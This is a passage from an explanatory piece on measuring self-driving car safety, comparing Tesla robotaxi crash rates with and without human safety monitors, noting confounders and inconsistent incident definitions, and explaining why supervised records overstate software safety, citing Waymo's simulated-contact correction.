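Tesla's driverless cars had a reported crash about every 80,000 miles, compared with every 57,000 in the earlier period with monitors. Dividing the crash rate with monitors by the driverless rate gives about 1.4, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. This doesn't show that monitors make the cars more dangerous, because the software had changed between the two periods, Tesla may have chosen easier routes for its first driverless cars, and both counts include crashes that other people caused. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two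 incidents from mid-June to mid-July, both of which involved a human driver hitting a stopped or parked Tesla.

The definition of an incident also matters. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports that a Tesla executive said in July that the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Both statements can be true if none of those crashes was notable, but an analyst can't combine the two sources without a common definition.

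A better test would run the same software version on the same routes in the same months, with monitors in half the cars. The developer would still need enough driverless crashes for a stable ratio. The test would also expose the public to the accidents that monitors are there to prevent, a risk that replaying takeovers avoids.

### Crediting the software with a supervised record

A good safety record under supervision does not show that the software is safe by itself. Tesla reported one crash every 6.36 million miles for drivers using Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against about one every 963,000 miles for its drivers not using it, according to Gioino. The first figure reflects the combined performance of the car and an attentive driver, and perhaps easier roads. It does not show how often the car would crash if the driver stopped watching.

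The error can be large, because removing the supervisor multiplies accidents by 1/P(S | A). In the running example, the factor is 100 if the two failures are independent, but only about 2.2 with the mix of ordinary and hard demands. A supervised record is therefore most misleading about the software when the supervisor catches most of the software's failures.

Schwall and colleagues correct for this by adding the simulated contacts to the actual ones. Waymo's cars had an actual contact about every 340,000 miles, but an actual or simulated contact about every 130,000 miles. Only the second figure approximates how the software would have performed alone, and Schwall and colleagues caution that it could change as their models of other drivers improve.
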